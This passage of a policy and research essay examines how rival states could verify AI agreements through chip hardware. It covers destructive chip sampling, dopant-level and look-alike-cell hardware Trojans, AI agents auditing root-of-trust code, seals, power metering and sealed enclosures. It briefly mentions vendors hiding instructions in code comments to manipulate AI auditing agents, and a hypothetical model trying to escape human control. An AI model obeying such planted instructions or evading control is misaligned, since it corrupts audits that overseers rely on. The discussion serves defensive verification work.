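To confirm that a chip matches its layout, examiners remove its layers one at a time, by polishing or etching, and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope. This destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres across, so Baker and colleagues propose spreading the work over many copies, for example by imaging a different layer on each. Examiners could also image only the parts that handle security. Baker and colleagues still call the method technically ambitious.

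Because the chips are lost, the agency can examine only a sample. Suppose someone has altered a share p of a large fleet, and the agency picks n chips at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the chips are altered and the agency examines 300, the chance that its sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Examining that many would destroy 3% of the cloud company's 10,000 accelerators.

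Fewer samples are enough if the cheating is extensive. A state that wanted to hide a large training run would need thousands of altered chips. If it had altered 2,000 of the 10,000, a sample of 14 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Finding one takes many more samples when very few chips are altered. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on a defence against tampering at the factory, gives the example of a batch of 100,000 chips of which 50 are altered. Examiners would have to destroy 8% of the batch to be 99% sure of finding one, or 99% of the batch if only one chip were altered.

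These figures assume a random sample. The agency should pick the chips itself, without warning, from racks in use, because a vendor or operator who chose them would supply sound ones. It should also agree beforehand on who pays for the destroyed chips, and let operators erase customers' data from them first.

Sampling is good at finding chips that someone has substituted or altered in part of a fleet. If the vendor put a flaw into every chip, the first chip examined will contain it, so the result depends on whether the examiners recognise it. If they have a chance d of recognising an altered chip, p in the formula becomes p × d. If their method cannot detect the flaw, d is zero, and examining 300 chips would be no better than examining one.

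Comparing good images of a chip with NVIDIA's layout could reveal a circuit that TSMC had added on its own initiative. It would not reveal a function that NVIDIA had written into the design, because the chip and the layout would match, and only someone who understood the design could object.

### Hidden changes that inspection missed

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a 2013 paper by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, describes a kind that adds no wires or transistors. Transistors depend on small amounts of impurities, called dopants, that the factory puts into particular areas of the silicon. The researchers swapped the type of dopant in an inverter, a circuit that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, so that it always gave a 1 while its wiring looked normal.

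They applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts one changing 128-bit value with another to produce each 128-bit number. Their version fixed all of one value and all but n bits of the other, where the attacker chooses n. Anyone who knew the fixed bits would have only 2^n possibilities to try. The output still passed the generator's built-in test and the standard statistical tests for random numbers, because encryption makes even predictable inputs look random.

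A weakened random number generator would undermine one of the agency's better options, making a new identity key inside the chip after sale. If the generator had only 32 unpredictable bits, whoever had weakened it could find the key by trying about four billion values on an ordinary computer. The agency could protect itself by mixing its own random bits with the chip's.

Becker and colleagues thought a special laboratory set-up might eventually identify dopants, but that doing so across millions of tiny transistors seemed impractical. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about large modern designs. It also cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Some designers have proposed circuits that detect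 tampering, but a factory that can alter the chip can alter those circuits too.

More recent work shows that a dishonest factory may not need to alter the dopants. Designers assemble most of a chip from a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. An electron microscope image taken from the back of the chip shows each type of cell as a pattern of bright dots, which are the vias that connect it to the wiring above. Examiners can compare each pattern with the cell that the layout specifies. Puschner and colleagues tried this in 2023 on four chips, after making a few replacements. Every replacement their method missed was on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, but they could not tell whether poor images or similar cells caused the misses.

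Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) answered that question using the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove the noise, then compared the patterns. On the 28-nanometre chip, they found five pairs of cells with different functions but identical dots. The 40- and 90-nanometre chips each had one such pair. In most of these pairs, the two cells do opposite things, such as passing on a signal and reversing it. A sharper microscope would therefore be of limited help, although equipment sensitive to dopants could separate some of the pairs at considerable cost.

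The team then designed versions of Ibex, a small open-source processor, with some cells replaced by their look-alikes. Two replacements in a 28-nanometre design, or three in a 65-nanometre one, were enough to give every program the highest privilege. The team simulated these designs but did not manufacture them, and used the existing pictures to judge what an examiner would see. This change would be obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden, and the team expects a Trojan that waited for a trigger to need many more replacements.

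In the same work, however, the team's method found every replacement that Puschner and colleagues had made. Designers can also avoid the problem by leaving the look-alike cells out of a design. For the 28-nanometre library, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area, delays and power use by less than 0.05% each. If the disclosed design contained none of these cells, finding one in an image would itself be evidence of tampering.

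Dorschel and colleagues assume an honest designer, but an agency cannot. A dishonest vendor could disclose a harmless design and have the factory build another that differed only in look-alike cells, and images of the chip would match both designs. Requiring vendors to leave out look-alikes would prevent this in future chips, but not in those already sold. AI chips have features much smaller than 28 nanometres, and the team predicts that look-alikes will become more common as features shrink, though it studied only one library at the smallest size.

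The best evidence at 7 nanometres is about whether a factory could fit a Trojan into a chip. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, tried to close openings for Trojans while three experts looked for new ways in. Even the most carefully optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

In all these cases, researchers created the changes themselves, so the studies are better evidence about the limits of inspection than about what vendors do. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. A vendor with a worldwide business would also take a large risk by putting one into every chip, because a single discovery could drive away most of its foreign customers.

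### AI agents as auditors and attackers

The shortage of experts who can review the design may be easing. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents that searches a root of trust's source code for flaws. One agent studies how the project is meant to work and which of its parts are trusted. Others read one file at a time, another rejects weak findings, and another tries to demonstrate the remaining findings using the project's own tests. In November 2026, the team reported results for three open-source projects: Caliptra, OpenTitan, and OpenPRoT, which makes firmware for the controllers that check a server's other parts.

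The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security flaws. That total overstates the number of distinct flaws, because 37 of the findings come from repeated scans of the same Caliptra code, and some of them are missing safeguards that would matter only in combination with another attack. Still, outsiders have been able to read these designs for years, and companies already use them in products, so code that only a vendor's staff can read probably contains at least as many flaws.

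To see how much the system misses, the team tested it on 34 known flaws in Caliptra's firmware. The maintainers fixed all of them after the AI models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. The system found 10 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, its agents spotted 18, but the reviewing stages wrongly dismissed eight. Results also varied between scans of the same code, and 16 of the 25 issues found in five scans of one Caliptra component appeared only once.

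A clean result from such a scan is therefore weak evidence that a design is sound. But scans are cheap, averaging about $8 to $180 per run on that component, depending on the model. An agency with access to source code could scan every firmware release many times with several models, and would then have better grounds for deciding quickly on an urgent fix. The system also works on hardware designs, and found five confirmed flaws in OpenTitan's Earl Grey. An agency would do best to use it before the factory makes the chips, while a designer can still correct the circuits and the boot ROM.

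The agency would still need people to judge the findings, and they may disagree. When more than one Caliptra expert reviewed the same finding, pairs of them agreed only 51% of the time on whether it was a real security flaw. One gave more weight than the other to missing safeguards that were not exploitable by themselves. These experts were colleagues on the same open project, and reviewers from rival states would also have political reasons to disagree. An agreement should therefore define what counts as a flaw before the search begins.

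MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use the same methods, but argue that attackers can already get similar help from general-purpose AI models and that maintainers benefit more. They withheld details of their findings partly because nobody can repair a boot ROM or a circuit in a chip that has already been sold.

AI tools that find flaws help maintainers less once chips are in use. If the agency finds a flaw in updatable firmware, it can have the flaw fixed. If it finds one in a boot ROM, it can only stop trusting the chip's reports, guard the chip physically or replace it. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it for as long as the chip runs. An H100 bought in 2023 and still running in 2030 will also have to withstand attackers using the AI models of 2030. If the source code stays secret, the vendor can search it with these tools while the agency cannot, so better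 tools would increase the vendor's advantage in finding flaws.

MacDonald and colleagues also assume that the code contains nothing meant to manipulate the agents reading it, such as instructions hidden in comments. An agency could not rely on this assumption, because a vendor that wanted to conceal a function would have a strong reason to try such manipulation. The agency could remove the comments before a scan and compare the results of models from different companies. The system also allows the agency to run models on its own computers, so a vendor's code would not have to go to an AI company in the maker state.

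## Would rival states accept chips whose first keys belonged to one of them?

Auditors with the full design of an H100 could still miss a hidden function, and no audit can rule out that someone copied a chip's identity key. A rival state that accepted such chips after a handover would therefore be taking a risk, and the kind of risk would depend on where the chips are.

Suppose the rival is China and the maker state is the United States. If H100s run in Shanghai, China may fear that the United States could use them to spy on Chinese companies or shut down Chinese data centres. If they run in Texas, China would rely on the chips' reports to tell whether American companies were keeping to an agreement, and would instead fear that someone had forged those reports.

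*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Most of the reports under an agreement between the two would therefore come from the United States, whose government has power over NVIDIA. Forged reports could matter more to China than a shutdown, though its public complaints have been about spying and shutdown.

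The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. If an agreement covered AI chips designed by Huawei, American officials would have to rely on reports from chips whose maker answers to the Chinese government. This shared worry might make a handover easier to negotiate, since each government could ask the other to hand over control of its chips in return for doing the same.

### Which transfers ease which fear

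The powers an agency could take over do not help equally with both fears.

| What the agency does | Fear of spying and shutdown, for chips in Shanghai | Fear of forged reports, for chips in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies identity keys | Little effect | Stops NVIDIA from certifying fake chips, but not from using copied keys |
| Judges reports | Stops NVIDIA from failing sound chips | Stops NVIDIA from passing bad firmware, if the agency has its own reference values |
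| Has the chip make a new identity key | Little effect | Makes old copies of the key useless, on chips that allow it |
| Countersigns firmware | Blocks new hostile firmware, but not functions already in the chip | Blocks new firmware written to falsify reports |
| Removes the vendor override | Stops NVIDIA from cancelling the countersignature | Stops NVIDIA from cancelling the countersignature |
| Issues licences to run | Adds another way to stop the chips | Little effect |

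Countersigning firmware helps with both fears, but it would probably help more in Texas, where the operator might cooperate with NVIDIA on the government's orders. In Shanghai, the operator can already refuse an update it distrusts, and the greater danger is a function built into the chip.

A host state would need less trust to accept a scheme that only verifies than one that can also stop chips. Suppose American intelligence officers secretly gained control of the agency. If the agency only read reports, they could learn where China's chips were and accuse China falsely, but Chinese data centres would keep running while China invited inspectors in to disprove the charge. If the agency also issued licences, they could shut those data centres down. Petrie and colleagues argue that a verification-only version of flexHEG, their proposed enclosure with its own guarantee processor, would give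 states no coercive power they did not already have.

For chips already sold, that argument applies to the agency but not to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA could sign firmware that stops an H100, it could still do so under a treaty that didn't use that power. A verification-only scheme also depends more on the reports, because nothing else in it would restrain a government that cheated.

Even letting outsiders read a chip's reports carries some risk of spying. An H100 is supposed to use a random number when it signs each report. Malicious firmware could use stolen data instead, and anyone who had the chip's signing key could recover up to 48 bytes from each report, enough for an encryption key. The report would look normal and its signature would pass verification. A host state would therefore have reason to care what firmware produced the reports, even if it let nothing else out of the building.

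### China's questions about NVIDIA's chips

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 to explain possible backdoors in the H20, an AI chip sold in China. TRT World (2025) reports that the regulator's statement pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking and location functions, and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. The regulator thus cited what Americans had said, not a fault that Chinese engineers had found in an H20.

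The regulator asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration had let NVIDIA resume H20 sales to China, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. It may therefore have been partly a bargaining move or a way to steer buyers towards Chinese chips.

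NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Even if NVIDIA's denial is true, China still has a reason to worry, because NVIDIA could add a kill switch in a later firmware update.

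The same post defends GPU-monitoring software as optional and under the user's control. That defence weakened in November 2026, when NVIDIA said it would require its location software at some cloud companies outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* quotes Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, calling national security and "U.S. technological leadership" core priorities for the company. He was about to testify before Congress and had reason to stress his loyalty, but Chinese officials can read the statement too.

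In 2025 a foreign regulator could cite only American proposals to track chips, but it may soon be able to cite a law, the Chip Security Act. Eastland quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that checking a chip's location by timing its replies requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. It also warns that foreign governments may distrust tracked chips anyway and turn to suppliers such as Huawei.

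### What China bought afterwards

President Trump said in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The US government changed its licensing rules in January 2026. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China then restricted the imports.

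Unnamed people told Reuters that by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending China's approval to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said in November that it was no longer shipping them. It did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

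Fear of backdoors explains only part of China's restrictions on American chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes them to concern about depending on American technology. It also cites a July report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models but wanted them to run finished models mainly on Chinese processors. This looks more like industrial policy than a security ban, since a backdoor would be at least as useful to a spy in a chip training a valuable model as in one running a finished model.

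Chinese companies kept buying from NVIDIA where they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that American export rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Unofficial prices for H200 servers roughly tripled in a year, according to one of CNA's sources. The buyers evidently considered the risk of backdoors acceptable, but they are companies with deadlines, so their choices are weak evidence about what the Chinese government would accept in a treaty or a military data centre.

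American conditions on the H200 could also have made a suspicious buyer more uneasy. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that they had to undergo third-party testing in the United States before going to China, to verify their performance and security for the American government. To a Chinese inspector, this would mean that the chips had been in American hands between manufacture and delivery. An agency that wanted China to accept its certificates would need to have observers there or run its own tests after the chips arrived.

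If dependence is China's main concern, moving the keys would address only part of it, because China would still need NVIDIA for new chips and replacement parts. Congress is considering a similar power over the machines that make chips. The first version of a bill called the Match Act would have barred companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing restricted machines already in use. Eastland reports that the revised version would instead require American permission for that servicing. China could therefore lose the use of equipment in its own factories without anyone sending a shutdown command.

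### Clipper and the weakened standards

NVIDIA's blog post supports its argument with the precedent of the Clipper chip of 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the American government, designed the chip to provide strong encryption while giving the government a way in through key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the keys. NVIDIA writes that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the government backdoor undermined users' confidence. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in making this case, because it was arguing against controls on its own products.

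Clipper is a good precedent for a handover in which NVIDIA gives the agency a copy of its signing key. Both could then sign firmware, and a thief could steal the key from either. Clipper is a poorer precedent for a countersignature, where neither party can approve firmware alone, or for a key divided among several countries so that no government can use it without the others. NVIDIA's argument about single points of failure also applies to its own firmware key, which can approve code for every H100.

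Publishing a chip's design would not settle whether its designers had a hidden purpose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two published American standards, the cipher DES and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. A rival's experts would want to know why the designers chose each constant and circuit over the alternatives. For the H100, only NVIDIA's engineers could answer, and the experts would have to take some of their answers on trust.

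### Inspecting with the other side's equipment

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with their instruments. Suppose an inspector measures a container's radiation to confirm that it holds a warhead. If the inspector brings the detector, the host may fear that it will record secrets of the warhead's design. If the host supplies it, the inspector may fear that the host has rigged it to give the expected reading.

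*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the general problem as a tradeoff between transparency and security. A state proving its compliance (the Prover) has to reveal enough to convince the other state (the Verifier) without making itself less secure. The paper cites arms control history as grounds for optimism, since new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

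Random selection can partly solve the detector problem. The host supplies ten identical detectors. The inspector picks one at random to use on the warhead and takes the other nine home to dismantle. The host keeps the used one in case it has recorded secrets. If the host rigged one detector, the inspector has a nine-in-ten chance of taking it home. If the host rigged two or more, the inspector is certain to take at least one home, although the inspector's experts still have to recognise the alteration.

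An agency could do the same with AI chips, but it would learn less. The detectors hold no secrets when they arrive, so if nine are sound, the tenth probably is too. Each H100 has its own identity key, and dismantling nine chips wouldn't show whether NVIDIA kept a copy of the tenth chip's key. Random selection can expose altered chips, which eases the fear of spying, but it can't remove the fear that someone is forging reports with copied keys.

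Treaty negotiators can agree on a new detector before anyone uses it, but a company in one of the countries concerned designed the accelerators in Texas and Shanghai, for customers who had no such dispute. In Texas, the Verifier has to worry about rigged readings because the host's side made the chips, while in Shanghai the host has to worry about what the chips record because an American Verifier's side made them.

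### From existing chips to a jointly approved design

Petrie and colleagues sketch a way to start with imperfect chips and end with ones that rival states would trust. It begins with companies' existing commercial desire to protect their models and data. When the sketch appeared in April 2025, a new American export framework was also due to require strict security at some foreign data centres. The researchers expected such demands to lead to a system that could also verify how chips were used.

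Early versions might use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a server or a small group of servers. Locks, seals, sensors and cameras would provide most of the physical security. If the sensors detected an intruder, the system could wipe its memory and perhaps the code it needs to start. Governments could then require these early versions for certain uses, such as data centres abroad that hold export-controlled models, and experience there would reveal the system's worst faults.

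Major governments might later decide that they had to coordinate, perhaps after a serious incident such as an advanced model trying to escape human control. Each would want evidence that the others were also holding back, for example that nobody was doing a training run above an agreed size without international approval. They could extend the existing system to the leading AI companies' data centres, and then to other data centres in case those companies moved secret projects there.

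The researchers accept that nobody could fully trust this arrangement, since no international body would have watched the chips being made. They hope that earlier testing would have built enough confidence for governments to rely on it temporarily, "in the absence of better options". The governments would meanwhile set up an international body to improve on it:

1. The designers share their documents and source code, and experts from the other side review each design decision with them.
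2. The reviewers investigate any choice that the designers cannot justify. They work around the flaws they find and list them for correction in the next generation.
3. Examiners dismantle sampled components and compare them with the documents.
4. AI systems write software for checking claims about how chips are used, and other AI systems spend at least as much computing power looking for faults in it.
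5. The body monitors the factories that make relevant chips and registers all powerful AI chips, so that nobody can build a secret data centre.
6. Engineers draft a new, internationally approved design based on what the review found, and overseers watch the factories that make its key parts.

*International Security Applications* describes possible safeguards at the factories, where each machine might be locked to the approved design until a representative of the body authorised a change, with staff from each bloc present at all times. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and officials would assign processors to test laboratories at random. Buyers would also receive devices at random, so that a state that had corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it. Examiners would test about one finished device in 1,000 in depth. If 1,000 devices in a large production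 run were bad, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them.

The sketch is meant to work even if some chips are flawed. Petrie and colleagues expect people to keep finding flaws in the early system, and rely on inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage to make them hard to exploit. A government that wanted to cheat would have to evade all three.

They also offer a simple model of when cheating would be worthwhile. In it, an agreement could be stable if cheaters were caught early enough that their chance of winning the race was at most 75%, and if governments saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development and valued victory at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

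In a rough calculation, the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. If the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and the cheater otherwise has a 75% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping to the agreement. If slow detection raised the cheater's chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.22. On this view, the chips' reports don't have to be impossible to forge, as long as they make a violation hard enough to hide that the other side learns of it, from the reports or from its spies, while it can still catch up. But the result depends heavily on how governments value victory and how dangerous they think the race is, and rivals may disagree about both.

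### What each side would count as enough

Petrie and colleagues want the new design for the long term, but would accept existing chips for a limited time if a joint review and dismantled samples revealed nothing alarming and other evidence supported the reports. The weakest part of their sketch is probably its first stage, in which the system would reach other countries as a condition of American export controls. The Chinese regulator objected to something close to this in 2025. This stage appears to be under way already, given NVIDIA's location requirement and the Chip Security Act, but without any joint review to follow it.

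*International Security Applications* raises doubts about existing commercial designs. Chip companies compromise on security as they rush to release products before their competitors, and few buyers can judge the result. The security features may also be too entangled with the rest of the chip for other manufacturers to copy. According to the paper, open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would avoid many of these problems, and an international review of each design choice would probably address most fears of hidden weaknesses. However, it adds that "sufficiently suspicious states" may insist on a completely new design made together.

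Petrie and Aarne point out that a state under verification could use its place in a joint design project to plant a weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser attack can open. They warn that such weaknesses may be very hard to guard against with confidence, especially in physical parts, which engineers cannot mathematically prove correct as they sometimes can with software.

Two blocs that could not work together might each build their own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every message would have to pass through both. If the two gave different outputs, the device would lock. Forging reports would be much harder, because both processors would have to produce the same false output. But either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output, so a state that feared shutdown more than forgery might refuse the arrangement.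 The processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps one bloc's box inside the other's. *International Security Applications* suggests that the extra parts might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, and that countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude.

How much a government needs to trust the chips also depends on what they are protecting. Evading a limit on training would take many compromised chips, which inspectors and spies have a fair chance of noticing, while stealing a model from a protected system might take only one. A government could therefore reasonably accept H100s with an agency's countersignature as evidence about large training runs, yet refuse to put its own most valuable model on them in a rival's data centre.

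Harack and colleagues set a higher standard because they assume that future treaties may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their proposal relies on new hardware built only for verification and a data centre, checked by both sides, that can run computations without revealing private data. Reports from an H100 could supplement this evidence, but a state that shared their assumptions would not accept those reports alone, even if an agency held all the keys that NVIDIA could hand over.

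## What can be done where the keys cannot be moved?

An agency can learn a good deal about a data centre without reports from its chips. Even if an H100 accepts only NVIDIA's firmware key, or a rival state suspects that someone copied the chip's identity key, inspectors can count the chips, meter their electricity, and monitor or limit the traffic between them. They would have to trust some hardware to do this, but both sides could examine it before it was installed.

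### Counting chips and sealing servers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections could begin immediately if the host state allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and set up cameras, mainly to show that declared chips had not left. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make AI chips and a developer can spread one training run across many small sites.

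Inspectors could also seal the servers, so that anyone who opened one between visits would leave a mark. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and constant video monitoring from nuclear inspections, and note that most data centres already have cameras. People have apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but a state hiding a large training run would have to do so many times. If it opened 500 servers and had a 99% chance of resealing each one perfectly, the chance of at least one visible mistake would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The seals would not expose a state with a flawless method.

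Technicians also have to open servers to replace broken parts, and these repairs could disguise tampering, so the agency would need rules for them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centres would take two to ten person-years, and that operators could have the adapted methods within one to three years.

Seals and cameras don't depend on any key in the chip. The agency has to trust its own seals, and the host state has to trust that the cameras don't record secrets. Neither can show what the chips are computing, but staff might be able to report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

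### Measuring power and limiting traffic

Large training runs use a lot of electricity at a steady rate, and data centres already meter their power. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training drew about 150 kilowatts on average. He rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection. But power data alone cannot be used to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate.

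Software that combines power use with other data, such as network traffic and how busy the chips are, has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would work well against a government unless inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code and could collect correctly labelled examples.

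Power readings may be more useful as a check on the operator's own records, in a method called compute accounting:

1. The operator records every job, the chip-hours it used, and the code and data behind it.
2. Inspectors choose some jobs and partly rerun them in a small data centre that both sides trust.
3. Power meters or other sensors provide an estimate of how much computing the whole site did.
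4. The agency subtracts the confirmed jobs from the total and works out whether the remainder could hide a violation.

Suppose the cloud company with 10,000 H100s accounts for all but 4% of its chip-hours in a 30-day month, leaving 288,000 chip-hours unexplained. An H100 can do at most 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At a third of that speed, the company could do about 7 × 10^23 operations in the unexplained hours. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so the company would need more than a year of such gaps to train one in secret.

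An operator could cheat by exaggerating how many chip-hours a job needed and using the spare hours for something else. To catch this, the agency would have to know how efficiently the chips could have done the job, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. They also want tests to detect code and data designed to pass a partial rerun. Each side would also have to believe that the trusted data centre wouldn't leak the jobs it reran, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

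Limiting traffic would avoid much of this difficulty. In a large training run, chips constantly exchange gradients, the corrections they calculate for a model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. At 400 kilobytes a second, the slow link could carry about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) each second, at four bytes per token. But sending one set of gradients for a model with 100 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take nearly three days, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

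They think that engineers could impose these limits with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing the operator's code. The agency would have to trust the equipment that limits the traffic and rely on its own seals and cameras to reveal any extra cable, but it would not have to trust anything inside the chips. The method suits sites whose operators say they only run finished models. Its main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train models over slower links.

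### A jointly built device on the network link

At a site that trains models legitimately, the agency would need to examine the traffic between servers instead of blocking it. This traffic passes through a network card in each server. Petrie and Aarne propose replacing this card with one that both sides have examined, which would also serve as flexHEG's guarantee processor. Amazon already puts its own network cards in servers built around NVIDIA's chips, so a company other than the GPU's maker can replace the card without redesigning the GPU.

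The card would compare the operator's claims with what the GPU did. As the GPU worked, the server would declare which blocks of memory each operation changed and how. The card would then read parts of the memory and recompute a sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne want it to keep up with one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell GPU. If it checked one in 192 operations at random, an operator who falsified 1,000 of them would have about a 0.5% chance of not being caught.

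That figure assumes that the card reads the true contents of the GPU's memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might falsify the readings, which pass through several other components on the way to the card. In 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory. If it still does, an agency might have to choose between the signed reports of confidential mode and a card that can check memory.

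The card could also limit which servers work together. It would encrypt everything it sent and give the decryption key only to cards on an approved list, so an operator could not secretly add more servers to a training run. The cards would need identity keys, but both sides could watch the factory that made the cards. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each side publish its own list of the cards' public keys, so that others could compare the lists.

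One rough estimate is that encrypting the traffic through a server's network card would take the equivalent of 0.5% of an H100's computing power. The links between GPUs inside a server carry about seven times as much data, and that data doesn't pass through the card. The card can therefore provide good evidence about work spread across many servers, but much weaker evidence about work inside one.

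Neither side would have to rely on a single manufacturer. The card could run its checks on an FPGA, whose uniform structure might make tampering easier to spot. It could also contain three processors from different makers and accept the result that at least two of them agree on, so that one corrupt processor could not change the result.

The estimates of readiness are fairly optimistic. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne allow two to four person-years to study existing network cards, 10 to 40 to design the processor, and at least 38 for the checking software. The total, including the seals, is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and they price the programme at $10 million to $100 million. They expect deployment within two to four years if the device fits easily into modern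 systems. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until chip designers built it in.

Installing the cards would cost far more than designing them. Epoch AI's estimates imply that NVIDIA sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, worth about $90 billion at $25,000 each. Petrie and Aarne guess that a 5% increase in data-centre costs might be acceptable if regulations required it. For those chips alone, 5% of the price would be $4.5 billion. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and software, which would be costly to replace.

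### A sealed enclosure with its own processor

A network card can only check data that passes through it, so the agency also has to ensure that the server has no other connection. The flexHEG enclosure would close off every other connection, so the agency would need to trust the GPU much less. A function hidden in an H100 could still stop the chip on a set date, but outsiders would find it much harder to send the chip a command or get stolen data out.

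One kind of enclosure only provides evidence of tampering. For example, its walls could contain a mesh of fine conductors, and the guarantee processor could compute its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting the mesh would change those properties, so the processor would lose the key and could no longer sign reports. NVIDIA would never handle this key, although the enclosure's maker might.

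The other kind of tamper protection also disables the chip, perhaps with capacitors that send it a damaging voltage. Engineers could add these to existing boards. Petrie and Aarne consider this protection necessary only for guarantees about future use, because a state might openly break the enclosure and keep using the chip. For verification alone, evidence of tampering is enough, and a host state that fears a shutdown would probably refuse anything more.

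Cooling and repairs make any enclosure harder to build. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall or carry heat across it. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam, which would let air through without leaving a straight path for a probe. Larger enclosures, which could hold a whole rack, are easier to design, but a single broken chip might force someone to open one. If 5% of chips failed each year, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 34% for an enclosure with eight chips and over 97% for one with 72. Spare chips inside would reduce the need for repairs.

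Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American security standard for hardware that protects keys. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM device. All four are small cryptographic processors, and engineers would have to adapt their protection to AI chips, which run much hotter. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat even the best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Ansari argues that the hardware should meet the standard of IAEA inspections, which is to make tampering evident, because nobody can make it impossible.

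Sealing every AI chip would be an enormous job. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the combined power draw of the chips it tracks at over 10 gigawatts, about what 14 million H100s would draw. An agency could start with the largest sites, since the agreements Baker and colleagues have in mind concern the use of thousands of chips for months. It would also have to inspect each server before sealing it, because the enclosure would not reveal earlier tampering.

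### How long old chips will matter

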